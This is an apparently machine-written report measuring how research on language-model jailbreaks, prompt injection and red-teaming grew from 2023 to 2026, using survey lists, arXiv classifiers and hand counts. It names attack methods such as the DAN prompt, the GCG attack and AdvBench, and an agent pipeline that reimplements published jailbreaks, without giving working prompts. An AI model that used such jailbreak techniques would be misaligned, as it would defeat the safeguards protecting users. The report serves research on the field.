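# The growth of jailbreak research and where it was published, 2023 to 2026

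## What counts as a jailbreak paper, and how research output is counted

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce output its developer trained or configured it to refuse, such as help with violent crime. Research on jailbreaks grew into a field of its own after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and made such a model available to anyone with a web browser. Researchers in machine learning, computer security and language processing publish this work in different places and use different words for the same thing, so even careful counts of the field can differ widely.

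### Four terms that overlap

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a jailbreak as an attack by a system's own user that aims to get around restrictions on its outputs. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately search a system for failures in order to report or fix them. Red teams in AI often look for inputs that bring out unwanted behaviour, according to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Many of those inputs are jailbreaks, but a red team may also look for privacy leaks or plain mistakes.

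In a prompt injection, a language model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against the wishes of its user or operator. The standard example is a web page with a hidden command that an assistant follows when asked to summarise the page. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection and notes that people often use the terms interchangeably. The programmer Simon Willison objects to treating them as the same in a blog post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" (Willison, 2024). His usage is better for counting papers because it separates two literatures with different attackers and victims. However, a search for "prompt injection" will also return jailbreak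 papers by authors who follow OWASP's usage.

The oldest of the four terms is adversarial example, which means an input that someone alters on purpose, often slightly, so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known early case, researchers made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a school bus, and an image classifier labelled it an ostrich. Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps working as intended when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. A jailbreak is related to an adversarial example, but it need not be a small change to an existing input. The model fails by answering a request it was meant to refuse, though its answer may be accurate.

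One paper can carry several of these labels. Jiang and colleagues' 2024 paper "WildTeaming at Scale: From In-the-Wild Jailbreaks to (Adversarially) Safer Language Models" fits under jailbreaks, red-teaming and robustness, but a title search for "red team" would miss it. "Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting" doesn't have the word "jailbreak" in its title, but *GuardrailAgent* (2026), a paper on jailbreak defence, cites both it and the WildTeaming paper. *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* (2025) doesn't have the word in its title either, although the paper describes its work as an automatic jailbreak framework. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) has only "red teaming" in its title but includes a chapter on jailbreak evaluation.

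Conversely, a paper with "jailbreaking" in its title may not be a jailbreak paper. "Automatic jailbreaking of the text-to-image generative AI systems", a 2024 workshop paper cited in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), concerns image generators, so whether it counts is doubtful under a definition that requires a text-generating model.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) draws another distinction, between safety evaluations and jailbreak evaluations. In a safety evaluation, testers send a harmful request unchanged and check whether the model answers. In a jailbreak evaluation, they alter the same request with an adversarial technique and check whether the model's safety behaviour gets worse. By that standard, a benchmark of unaltered harmful requests isn't jailbreak research. The two will be hard to separate with a keyword search, since both kinds of abstract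 mention harmful prompts and refusals.

### Where the papers appear

The delays in the table are approximate, and they run from submission to appearance for a paper that reviewers accept at the first attempt.

| Place of publication | Main examples | Review | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint archive | arXiv | Moderators check the topic; no peer review | Days |
| Machine learning conferences | International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) | Peer review, one main deadline a year | Six to seven months |
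| Security conferences | IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, USENIX Security, ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) | Peer review, often several deadlines a year, sometimes with a round of revision | Six months to over a year |
| Language-processing conferences | Meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and its sister conferences | Peer review, largely through a shared rolling system | Five to eight months |
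| Workshops | One- or two-day meetings attached to a conference | Lighter review, often no formal proceedings | Two to four months |
| Journals | Periodicals in computing and security | Often several rounds of peer review | Often a year or more |

Papers on a new subject appear on arXiv first, then at workshops, and later in conference proceedings. A team that began work on ChatGPT in early 2023 could submit to NeurIPS in May and present in December. If it missed that deadline, it could submit to ICLR in the autumn and present in May 2024, so its 2023 work would be counted in 2024. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS publish their lists of accepted papers online, which makes a public tracker of their safety papers possible.

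Rejection and resubmission lengthen the delay between preprint and publication. *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* cites a comprehensive assessment of jailbreak attacks as a preprint from February 2024. *JailMeter* (2026) cites the same assessment as a paper at the ACL meeting in Vienna, which opened about 17 months later, on 27 July 2025. By then the title had a new first word, "Jailbreakradar", so a program that matches exact titles would count the preprint and the conference paper as two works. Adding up totals from several venues causes the same double counting on a larger scale, because one piece of work can be a preprint, a workshop paper and a main conference paper in turn.

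Leaving out preprints is a poor remedy because it would exclude many of the newest papers, which are a large part of the total in a field this young. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, lists as one of its limitations that much of the research is in repositories without peer review. On a related subject, *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) drew 83 of its 227 studies (36.6%) from arXiv, partly because recent work was still under review.

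Some jailbreak papers appear in unexpected venues, and some are shorter than a full paper. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaking in the age of AI agents, cites a 2025 paper from the main computer vision conference and a three-page student abstract from the proceedings of a general AI conference. Anyone counting jailbreak papers has to decide whether to include such short abstracts.

### Three ways of counting

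The easiest method is a keyword search of titles, or of titles and abstracts. It is fast, and anyone can repeat it if the researcher publishes the search terms. But it misses papers that use other words and includes papers that use the same words for something else. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) searched titles and abstracts through Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and then had to filter out work on "iOS jailbreak", the removal of Apple's restrictions from a phone. Broader terms find more relevant papers but also more irrelevant ones. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of flaws in language model security research, used a list that included "prompt" and "learning". At a machine learning conference, "learning" would match a large share of the papers, and people would have to read through the results to pick out the relevant ones.

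Some keyword counts are also published without their search terms. The NIST taxonomy mentions more than 11,354 references on adversarial machine learning on arXiv since 2021, as of July 2024. In slides on the 2025 edition, Vassilev attributes the number to an arXiv search. Neither source gives the search terms, so nobody can repeat the search or estimate its errors. Adversarial machine learning is also a much wider subject than jailbreaks and includes attacks on training data and privacy.

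A hand-kept list avoids irrelevant matches because a person has looked at each entry. The best-known example is Nicholas Carlini's running list of adversarial example papers on arXiv. The coverage of such lists depends on what the keeper notices and thinks belongs, and both can change over the years. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) uses 932 arXiv papers, dated from the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2026, from the curated Promptfoo LLM Security Database, which has no published criteria for inclusion. The paper argues that any bias towards popular topics would only strengthen its finding that researchers neglect certain types of attack. That is a fair defence of the finding, but it doesn't apply to measuring growth. If the curators collected papers more thoroughly in 2025 than in 2023, the list would grow faster than the field.

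The newest method sorts papers automatically, using either a classifier trained on human judgements or a language model that compares each abstract with a written definition. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), built a classifier for AI safety research. Staff first labelled articles by hand, then wrote simple labelling rules based on keywords and other clues, keeping those with at least 74% precision on a development set. ETO used these rules to roughly label a large training set, trained a classifier on those labels, and ran it on every English-language AI article in its corpus. ETO asks readers to treat the resulting numbers as estimates. Its definition of AI safety research is broad, covering explainability and bias as well as robustness.

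ETO considered publication year as one of the clues for its rules. Using it may well improve the labels, since safety papers are mostly recent. But if a classifier is more likely to include a paper because it is recent, part of the growth in its paper counts comes from the classifier itself.

Automated classifiers also have trouble with rare subjects. If 1% of the papers in an archive are on the subject, and a classifier finds all of them but also wrongly accepts 1% of the rest, about half of the papers it returns will be wrong. Language models that read abstracts have the same problem, and they can repeat one misreading of the definition across thousands of papers. Fixing the model version and publishing the prompts lets others rerun the procedure, although they will also reproduce its errors. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* did both when it used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract attacks from 932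 papers.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure the errors of all three methods. Precision is the share of returned papers that are jailbreak papers, and recall is the share of all jailbreak papers that the search returns.

Take an invented archive in which 400 papers in one year are really about jailbreaks. A search returns 350 papers, and 280 of them are about jailbreaks. Precision is 280/350, or 80%. Recall is 280/400, or 70%. The total of 350 is only 12.5% below the truth, which looks respectable, but that is because 70 wrong papers partly make up for 120 missing ones. In general:

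returned papers = true papers × recall ÷ precision

If recall and precision stay the same from year to year, they cancel out of any growth rate, and even a mediocre search can measure growth well. A change in either can distort the rate. Suppose the true number doubles to 800 the following year, and recall rises to 90% because authors have settled on the word "jailbreak", while precision stays at 80%. The search now returns 900 papers, 2.57 times as many as the year before, although the field only doubled. Something like this may well have happened in 2023, when the vocabulary was new.

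Precision is easy to estimate by reading a random sample of the results. Recall is much harder to estimate because it depends on papers nobody has found, and most published counts don't include it.

### Measuring growth

Imagine a collection with 100 jailbreak papers among 20,000 in 2023, and 400 among 30,000 in 2025.

| Measure | Formula | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Share | papers on the subject ÷ all papers in the same collection and period | 0.5% in 2023, 1.33% in 2025 |
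| Growth factor | last ÷ first | 4 |
| Compound annual growth rate | (last ÷ first)^(1/years) − 1 | 100% a year |
| Doubling time | years × ln 2 ÷ ln(last ÷ first) | 1 year |

"Years" means the year of the later count minus the year of the earlier one, so 2023 to 2025 is two years even though the data cover three calendar years. Using three would lower the annual rate in the example from 100% to 59%.

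A rising count doesn't by itself show that researchers turned to a subject, since the whole collection may have grown. The count equals the size of the collection times the share, so

growth factor of the count = growth factor of the collection × growth factor of the share

In the example, the collection grew by a factor of 1.5 and the share of jailbreak papers by a factor of 2.67, so the number of jailbreak papers grew by a factor of 4. If the share had stayed the same, there would still have been 150 jailbreak papers in 2025 because the collection grew.

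Growth factors are unreliable when the first count is small. If a search finds 5 papers in the first year and 200 in the last, the growth factor is 40, but finding five more papers from the first year would halve it. Any series on jailbreaks that starts in 2022 or earlier has this weakness. Scaling up a count for part of a year can also mislead, because conference deadlines and meetings bunch papers into certain months.

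### Robustness research before ChatGPT

AI safety research was already a large field when jailbreak papers appeared. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, measured it for CSET using CSET's Map of Science, which groups publications into clusters according to who cites whom. A keyword search gave them 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a safety term and at least half the papers were about AI. They cut the list to 13 by reading 20 to 30 titles per cluster. They then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each remaining cluster and dropped those in which fewer than 40% of papers looked relevant. This left eight clusters with 15,197 papers. Three of the eight were on robustness.

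The largest of the three robustness clusters had 4,406 of their 6,154 papers (72%). Almost all were about creating adversarial examples or defending against them, and 96% of the cluster was judged relevant, give or take 10 points. The other two had 967 papers (82% relevant) and 781 papers (79%), and both included some work on adversarial examples alongside other topics such as data poisoning and verification. The clusters had almost no papers before 2014, then grew slowly from about 2015 and quickly from around 2017. The eight safety clusters together held less than 1% of the papers in AI clusters.

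The relevance percentages measure precision. Toner and Acharya didn't measure recall, and they say that plenty of relevant papers are probably in clusters they didn't select. Their choice of keywords may also partly explain the finding that adversarial examples dominated robustness research. Three of the ten robustness terms ("adversarial learning", "adversarial example" and "machine learning security") relate to deliberate attacks, while they left out "distributional shift", a common name for accidental failure in unfamiliar conditions, because too many other areas of machine learning use it. The finding that adversarial examples formed a large, tightly connected literature is much more reliable, since it rests on citations and on a sample of papers that people read.

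The analysis used the Map of Science as it stood before an update in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The classic adversarial examples of that period were altered photographs. The analysis also mentions attacks on speech recognition and language processing, but language models don't appear in its descriptions of the three robustness clusters.

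## Jailbreak and red-teaming preprints on arXiv

No published count of jailbreak preprints on arXiv seems to cover every year from 2022 to 2026 and give its search terms. The best substitutes are surveys and reading lists with dated entries. Their totals are lower bounds because none is complete, but they show that the literature barely existed in 2022 and that more than 100 papers appeared in 2023.

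### From online forums to preprints

Users wrote jailbreaks before researchers studied them. The preprint *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (May 2023) traces the term "prompt injection" to blog posts from 2022. Bloggers soon applied "jailbreak" to the same thing, and the word caught on in Reddit forums about ChatGPT, where a prompt called DAN ("Do Anything Now") became popular. Researchers then began to collect users' prompts. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes a study in which Shen and colleagues identified 666 jailbreak prompts in circulation.

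Three preprints from the summer of 2023 did much to make this material a research subject. Carlini and colleagues posted "Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?" on 26 June and published it at NeurIPS that December. They asked whether a model trained to be harmless stays harmless when a user tries to defeat the training. Existing attacks on text models mostly failed in their tests, but the team argued that those attacks were too weak to show that the models were robust. The argument came from older work on adversarial examples, where many defences had looked sound until someone tried a stronger attack.

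Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt posted "Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" on 5 July 2023, and it also appeared at NeurIPS that year. They argued that safety training fails because it can conflict with a model's training to be helpful, and because it covers fewer situations than the model's abilities do. *Against The Achilles' Heel*, a 2024 survey of red-teaming by Lin, Mu and colleagues, groups attacks by the ordinary capability that each one exploits and credits Wei and colleagues with the observation behind this scheme.

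"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models", which Zou and colleagues posted on 27 July, is probably the most reused of the three papers. It supplied AdvBench, a set of harmful requests on which later authors could test their own methods, and GCG, an automated attack that became a baseline for later work. In Ecosyste.ms' *Awesome-Jailbreak-on-LLMs* (2024), a copy of a public reading list, five attack papers from 2024 have short names built on "GCG". In December 2024, more than 16 months after the preprint, the list still gave arXiv as the only place of publication for Zou and colleagues' paper.

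Few papers on the subject had passed peer review by August 2023. In *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes*, a survey from that month, 3 of the 15 papers on language model vulnerabilities (20%) had passed peer review, compared with 27 of the 36 papers on threats (75%). The authors chose the papers from their own knowledge of the field, so the percentages may not represent the wider literature.

### The yearly figures

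*Safety at Scale* (Ma, Gao et al., 2025) surveys research on the safety of large AI models. According to a *Reading Note*, the quarterly counts in its chart add up to 20 papers for 2021, 24 for 2022, 123 for 2023 and 223 for 2024. Many of these papers are not about jailbreaks, because the survey also covers image models and threats such as data poisoning. The first version came out on 2 February 2025, which left little time to include papers from the last months of 2024.

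The listing for the April 2026 version gives 706 papers, 316 more than the four yearly totals combined. The additional papers may not all date from 2025 and early 2026, since authors who revise a survey can also add older ones.

Lin and colleagues' survey is closer to the subject and ends with a full list of papers. It has no yearly totals, so the figures here come from a hand count made for this report in October 2026, with each distinct work counted once under the year in its reference. The list has 259 works: 2 from 2022, 154 from 2023 and 103 from 2024. Some of them cover prompt injection or models that handle images.

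The survey first appeared around the start of April 2024, so the 2024 figure probably covers only about three months. If so, researchers were producing red-teaming papers at more than twice the average rate of 2023. Lin and colleagues write in their introduction that they surveyed 129 papers, half the number in their own list, so the estimated size of the literature depends heavily on which count is used.

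The reading list at Ecosyste.ms is narrower. Its two main tables of attacks had 109 entries in the copy from December 2024. A second original count, also from October 2026, is based on the month in each linked paper's arXiv identifier, or the year of the venue if the paper has no identifier. One entry is from 2022, 27 are from 2023 and 81 are from 2024. The count excludes the list's separate tables for subjects such as attacks that combine text with images.

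The list also prints a date beside each entry, often later than the date of the preprint. "GPTFUZZER", for example, is listed under June 2024, but its preprint is from September 2023. By the printed dates, 1 of the same 109 entries is from before 2023, 16 are from 2023 and 92 are from 2024, so the growth factor from 2023 to 2024 is almost 5.8 instead of 3.0.

Even the lower factor may be too high. The list's keeper started it in June 2024, so they had to search for papers from 2023 but could add new ones as they came out. The list has only 27 attack papers from 2023, while Lin and colleagues' list has 84.

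Yearly figures for 2025 and 2026 are scarcer. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) gives them for research on robots and other physical systems that run on large AI models. Its collection has 5 attack papers from 2024, 21 from 2025 and 30 from 2026 up to 15 August, so attack research in this branch was still growing in 2026. But only 14 of the 58 attack papers concern language models alone, and 25 concern models that turn images and instructions into a robot's movements.

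The last row of the table covers all research on language models, for comparison. It comes from *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025), which used a language model to pick out the relevant papers from computer science conferences.

| Collection | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Growth factor, 2023 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of large models, all threats (Ma and colleagues) | 24 | 123 | 223 | – | – | 1.8 |
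| Red-teaming (Lin and colleagues; original count) | 2 | 154 | 103 (first months) | – | – | – |
| Jailbreak attacks by date of linked paper (Ecosyste.ms; original count) | 1 | 27 | 81 (to early December) | – | – | 3.0 |
| The same attacks by printed date (original count) | 1 | 16 | 92 (to early December) | – | – | 5.8 |
| Attacks on embodied agents | 1 | 1 | 5 | 21 | 30 (to 15 August) | 5.0 |
| Defences for embodied agents | 0 | 3 | 8 | 27 | 23 (to 15 August) | 2.7 |
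| All language model research at conferences | 2,027 | 3,854 | 7,109 | – | – | 1.8 |

The growth factor of 5.0 for attacks on embodied agents means very little because it starts from a single paper. The rows also overlap, so they can't be added up. The 932 arXiv papers that *Talk is (Not) Cheap* draws on give a better sense of the total.

### What a keyword search would miss

The 109 attack papers in the reading list can also be used to test a title search. Of their titles, 76 (70%) contain "jailbreak" or a longer form such as "jailbreaking". Adding "red team" and "red-teaming" to the search finds 2 more. Another 19 titles contain "attack" or "adversarial", but searching arXiv for those words would also return many papers on image classifiers and network security. The other 12 titles contain none of these words.

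The real recall of a title search for "jailbreak" is probably below 70%, because someone who keeps a list of jailbreak papers is more likely to notice a paper with the word in its title. The search would miss all three of the influential preprints from 2023, because Carlini's and Zou's titles don't use the word and "jailbreak" doesn't match "Jailbroken".

The recall of a title search may also have changed over time. The word is in 17 of the 27 titles from 2023 (63%) and 59 of the 81 from 2024 (73%), so a title search would have found 3.5-fold growth instead of 3.0-fold. With so few papers, the difference could be chance, but it is also consistent with authors settling on a common word.

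Searching abstracts would find some of the missing papers but also add others that mention jailbreaks only in passing. The abstract of *Safety at Scale*, for example, mentions jailbreaks once, in a list of threats that also includes data poisoning and model theft. An abstract search would count this survey the same as a paper entirely about jailbreaks.

Unfinished years are a problem for any of these methods. The reading list was last updated on 4 December 2024, so almost a month of that year is missing. Scaling up the 30 attack papers on embodied agents from 2026 would give about 48 for the full year, but this assumes that the collection was complete up to early August and that papers appear evenly over the year, and neither is likely.

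Counting only papers with a conference or workshop venue would hide the growth altogether. In December 2024, the reading list included such a venue for 17 of its 27 attack papers from 2023, but for only 16 of its 81 from 2024. The total tripled, but the number with a venue stayed flat, mostly because of peer-review delays. The venue entries also contain errors. For example, one paper is listed under ACL 2024, but its link leads to the proceedings of a different conference, held in 2023.

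### Growth compared with the rest of arXiv

Language model research as a whole grew quickly in the same years, so some growth in jailbreak papers would have happened anyway. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* counted 1.9 times as many language model papers in 2023 as in 2022, and 1.8 times as many in 2024 as in 2023.

The safety papers in Ma and colleagues' survey grew by a factor of 5.1 in 2023, much faster than language model papers, and at the same rate as language model papers in 2024. Taken literally, these figures mean that safety work's share of language model research rose in the first full year after ChatGPT and then stayed the same. In the reading list, papers on jailbreak attacks grew by a factor of 3.0 in 2024, about 1.6 times the growth of language model papers, which suggests that their share kept rising. These comparisons are rough because conference papers appear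 months after the corresponding preprints.

A comparison with arXiv's whole computer science section is harder, because none of the jailbreak collections includes yearly totals for it. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the limitations of language models, provides indirect evidence. Language model papers made up a steadily rising share of the arXiv papers in its collection, passing 30% by late 2024, so they must have grown faster than arXiv papers overall. Jailbreak papers seem to have grown faster still, so they very probably outgrew arXiv computer science as well, though by how much is unknown.

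One in three of the language model papers in *LLLMs* dealt with the models' limitations. Jailbreaks can account for only part of that share, since limitations also include failures that occur when no one is attacking the model.

### Attacks, defences and evaluation

Lin and colleagues sort their list by type of paper. In the original count, 136 entries are attacks (52%), 61 are defences (23%) and 25 are benchmarks or metrics (10%). The rest are surveys, taxonomies and reports of new phenomena. The total is 260 entries for 259 works because one paper is listed under both attack and defence.

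Attack papers outnumbered defence papers by 84 to 31 in 2023, but by only 50 to 30 in the part of 2024 that the list covers. Defences may lag behind attacks because researchers need a known attack before they can test a defence against it. But the second period is short, and a survey of red-teaming tends to cover attacks more thoroughly than defences.

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) examines papers cited in "systematisation of knowledge" articles, a type of survey common in computer security. Among the cited papers, attack papers have outnumbered defence papers every year since about 2016, well before ChatGPT, with the largest gap in 2021. The gap narrows after 2022, which the paper attributes to the time it takes for surveys to cite new papers. This delay lowers both counts and so shrinks the difference between them, but it wouldn't by itself explain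 the change in proportions in Lin and colleagues' list.

The survey of embodied agents, by contrast, includes 61 defence papers and 58 attack papers. It was designed to cover both kinds, and many of its papers are from 2025 and 2026, when defenders had more known attacks to work on. The ratio of two attacks to every defence therefore applies to red-teaming papers up to early 2024 and may not hold for the field today.

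Some counts, such as the one in *Whose Safety?* (2026), combine attack and defence research. In that study of papers at AI conferences, the combined share of robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. The paper links the rise to safety researchers' move towards large language models. The combined figure doesn't show whether attack or defence research gained more.

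### Why evaluation falls behind

Lin and colleagues list 23 benchmarks, about one for every six attack papers, and a benchmark needs continual work to include new attacks. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that jailbreak techniques change faster than the tests built to measure them. When a new attack comes out, engineers have to understand the paper, rewrite the method to fit a testing framework and check that it performs as reported. Fang and colleagues put the resulting delay at weeks or months. A model's measured robustness can therefore be out of date even if the model hasn't changed.

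They address this by automating the conversion. One AI agent draws up a plan from the paper, a second writes the code, and a third checks the code against the plan. They tried this on 30 attacks, 22 with official code and 8 with only the text of the paper. Conversion took 28.2 minutes on average, and 82% of runs finished within an hour.

On average, the reproduced attacks succeeded 0.26 percentage points more often than the original papers reported. This difference is small because larger errors cancelled out, with 16 attacks above the published figure and 14 below. The typical gap was 5.7 points, and results ranged from 16 points too low to 20 too high. When a reproduction fell more than 10 points short, the system tried again and kept the new version if it did at least as well. It did not retry when a result was too high, so the procedure pushed the average up.

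Some new papers may also take longer to convert. Fang and colleagues included only attacks with reported results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, another shared set of tests. Papers with their own data and definition of success are harder to compare and may be harder to convert.

Fang and colleagues compared all 30 attacks on the same 10 models using AdvBench, which was about three years old by the July 2026 version of their preprint. The newest models tested, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, were from 2025.

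## The running arXiv list of adversarial example papers, and the share about language models

Collections of jailbreak papers show that the subject grew, but not whether researchers on adversarial robustness moved to it from other work. Answering that requires a collection that covers adversarial robustness research from both before and after ChatGPT. The closest is Nicholas Carlini's list of adversarial example papers on arXiv, which stopped in September 2025. A research group at Waseda University in Tokyo now continues it with a classifier. In a count of titles made for this report, about a third of the papers in the continuation for August 2026 are clearly about language models, or nearly half if doubtful titles are included.

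### From 1,000 papers to 13,697

Carlini (2019) said in an August talk, *Recent Advances in Adversarial Machine Learning*, that the literature had over 1,000 papers and was growing by more than one a day. By its last update in November 2019, his reading list for newcomers (Carlini, 2018) pointed readers to an unfiltered list of "1000+" papers.

A paper belonged on the full list if it was mainly about adversarial examples or used them extensively, whatever its quality. Peter Lorenz keeps a parallel list with the same rule and credits Carlini with the idea. In *Adversrial Examples (Related Work)*, he explains that a program adds new arXiv papers with a probability based on the words in each one, and that he removes those that don't belong about twice a week. He warns that some of his decisions may be inconsistent and that he may have missed papers.

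Carlini's reading list equates adversarial examples with evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes the input to a model that has already been trained. This definition excludes attacks that tamper with training data. Jailbreaks are a borderline case because they are also attacks through the input, but many papers on them don't mention adversarial examples.

The list had 13,697 entries when updates stopped, according to *New pages*, Waseda University's announcement of the list's continuation. If it had about 1,000 in August 2019, it grew by an average of 5.7 papers a day over the next six years, probably more slowly at the start and faster at the end.

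*AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a test of whether AI systems can break published defences, reached a similar total. Its authors ran a simple word-based classifier over arXiv and kept about one paper in 60, leaving just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples. They then used GPT-4o to pick out 1,652 possible defence papers, checked these by hand and kept 211 that were certainly defences, had public code and differed enough from one another. Most of the drop from 1,652 to 211 may come from the requirements for code and variety, so the drop doesn't measure GPT-4o's precision.

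### Waseda University's continuation

Waseda University's continuation of the list covers arXiv submissions from 15 September 2025. By its 1 September 2026 update, it had 2,806 papers, or about eight a day. Adding these to Carlini's entries gives 16,503, but the two lists follow different procedures.

Waseda's classifier weights each word in a paper more heavily if it is frequent there and rare in other papers. It combines the weights into a probability that the paper belongs on the list. The group trained it on Carlini's 13,697 entries, and the page shows every paper with a probability of at least 40%, arranged by month.

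A low cut-off lets in some unrelated papers. The October 2025 entries include "System Password Security: Attack and Defense Mechanisms" (41%) and a paper about ResNet, a standard image classifier (44%). The August 2026 entries include a paper on the General Lotto game, a mathematical contest (40%). The continuation also has many papers on backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model during training. Most of these would not qualify under a strict reading of Carlini's rule.

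The continuation lists only 39 papers for the second half of September 2025, but 289 for October. At October's rate, those 16 days would have had about 150. The weekly updates probably missed most of the papers from the first two weeks, so a plot that joins the two lists will show a dip that doesn't reflect a fall in research.

Eight papers a day is only a rough estimate of the current rate. It is well above the 2019 rate, but the comparison with Carlini's later years is much less certain because the continuation of the list covers more subjects.

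### Sorting two months of titles

The table counts all 515 titles listed for October 2025 and August 2026 by the system each paper attacks or defends. This original count was made in October 2026.

A title counted as clearly about a language model in any of these cases:

- It names a text-generating language model, including a multimodal or reasoning model.
- It names a system built on such a model, such as an AI agent or a chatbot that looks up documents before answering.
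- It mentions jailbreaks or prompt injection, unless the target is an image or video generator.

The image category includes titles about images, video, faces, image generators and CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions but doesn't write text. Everything else went under "other", including titles that don't name a target.

| Target, judged by title | October 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
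| Language model, clear | 82 (28.4%) | 73 (32.3%) |
| Language model, doubtful | 30 (10.4%) | 31 (13.7%) |
| Image, video or image-text model | 40 (13.8%) | 38 (16.8%) |
| Other or not stated | 137 (47.4%) | 84 (37.2%) |
| All titles | 289 | 226 |

The language-model share was between 28% and 39% in October 2025 and between 32% and 46% in August 2026. Samples of this size often differ by four points by chance, and the seven-point rise in the upper figure could also be chance. The number of papers clearly about language models fell from 82 to 73, but their share rose because the "other" group fell much further, from 137 to 84. The season may also matter, since ICLR's deadline is in early autumn.

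Of the 61 doubtful titles, 10 concern models that turn images and instructions into a robot's movements. These models are often built on language models but produce movement rather than text. Another 8 titles refer to "vision-language models" without making clear whether the model writes text or only matches pictures with captions, as in "Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models". The remaining 43 don't form a single group. One of them, "Tripwire: Triggering Aligned Refusal via Statistically Certified Safety Neurons", is almost certainly about a language model but doesn't name one.

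The "other" group includes papers that use a language model only as a tool against something else, and papers on detecting AI-written text. Another reader would classify some titles differently, but probably not enough to move the share outside the ranges above.

The image category is less reliable because many traditional papers test their methods on photographs without saying so in the title. "MemLoss: Enhancing Adversarial Training with Recycling Adversarial Examples" could be one of them. The count of 38 to 40 image papers a month is therefore a minimum.

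The language-model group changed more in subject than in size between the two months. Titles containing "jailbreak", alone or inside a longer word, fell from 27 of the 82 clear titles in October (33%) to 10 of the 73 in August (14%). Titles with "agent" rose from 18 (22%) to 27 (37%), and those with "prompt injection" from 8 to 11. Two months are too few to establish a trend, but they show how counting jailbreak papers by keyword can mislead. Judged by "jailbreak" titles alone, work on language models would seem to have fallen by almost two-thirds, when the number of papers fell by about a tenth.

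The two months also give a rough yearly estimate. If they are typical, about 850 of the 2,806 papers in the continuation are clearly about language models, or nearly 1,200 if the doubtful ones are included. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 400 papers on attacks on language models and more than 200 on defences for all of 2023 to 2025. Those totals look considerably too low for a literature this broad, although they may be based on a stricter definition.

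### Why a score of 0.998 says little about jailbreak papers

Waseda reports an AUC of 0.998 for its classifier on held-out papers, which it hadn't seen in training. This means that if someone randomly picks one paper that belongs on the list and one that doesn't, the classifier will give the first a higher score about 998 times out of 1,000.

That is an excellent result, but it is an average over all the papers on the list, and most of them may be about older subjects. Suppose that 5% of the listed papers in the test were about jailbreaks. If the classifier ranked the other 95% above 99.95% of unlisted papers, and the jailbreak papers above only 97%, the overall AUC would still be 0.998:

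0.95 × 0.9995 + 0.05 × 0.97 ≈ 0.998

As an invented example, suppose a typical jailbreak paper scores higher than 97% of unlisted papers, and arXiv receives 10,000 unrelated papers in a month. Then 300 of those unrelated papers would score higher than the jailbreak paper. The continuation shows only 226 papers for August 2026, so it could not include the jailbreak paper. The classifier would miss a large part of the jailbreak literature with no visible effect on its AUC.

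The test papers came from the same list as the training papers, so the test can't show how well the classifier handles words that became common later, such as the names of new agent systems. The test also treats Carlini's decisions as correct. If he left out a jailbreak paper because it wasn't about adversarial examples, the test counted a low score for that paper as correct.

The scores of the 515 titles suggest that the problem is real:

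| Classifier's score | Titles, both months | Clearly about language models |
|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 122 | 12 (10%) |
| 60–89% | 202 | 61 (30%) |
| 40–59% | 191 | 82 (43%) |

Papers about language models are rare among the classifier's highest-scoring papers and common near the 40% cut-off. In August 2026, the median score was 55% for papers clearly about language models and 78% for image papers. Of the 37 papers in the language-model group with "jailbreak" in the title, 12 scored below 50%. Some jailbreak papers very probably scored just under 40% and so aren't on the list.

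Omitting papers of this kind would make the language-model share too low. It is hard to say by how much, because a lower cut-off would also let in more papers that don't belong. Some of the language-model papers near the cut-off are only loosely connected with robustness, such as "AndroidReality: How Far Are Mobile Agents from the Real World?" (40%). Checking a random sample of papers scoring between 20% and 39% by hand would settle much of this.

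A better classifier wouldn't remove all of the uncertainty, however, because part of it comes from how "adversarial example" is defined. Under a strict definition, papers about language models are still a minority, as the top row of the table suggests. If the definition includes jailbreaks, prompt injection and attacks on agents, the language model share is probably at or above the upper figures from the title count.

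### Did work on images shrink?

Research on systems other than language models is still much larger than it was in 2019. Without the titles that clearly or possibly concern language models, the continuation has 177 papers for October 2025 (5.7 a day) and 122 for August 2026 (3.9 a day). Carlini put the whole field in 2019 at "over a paper a day". Even the titles that clearly concern images come to about 1.3 a day, which is a minimum.

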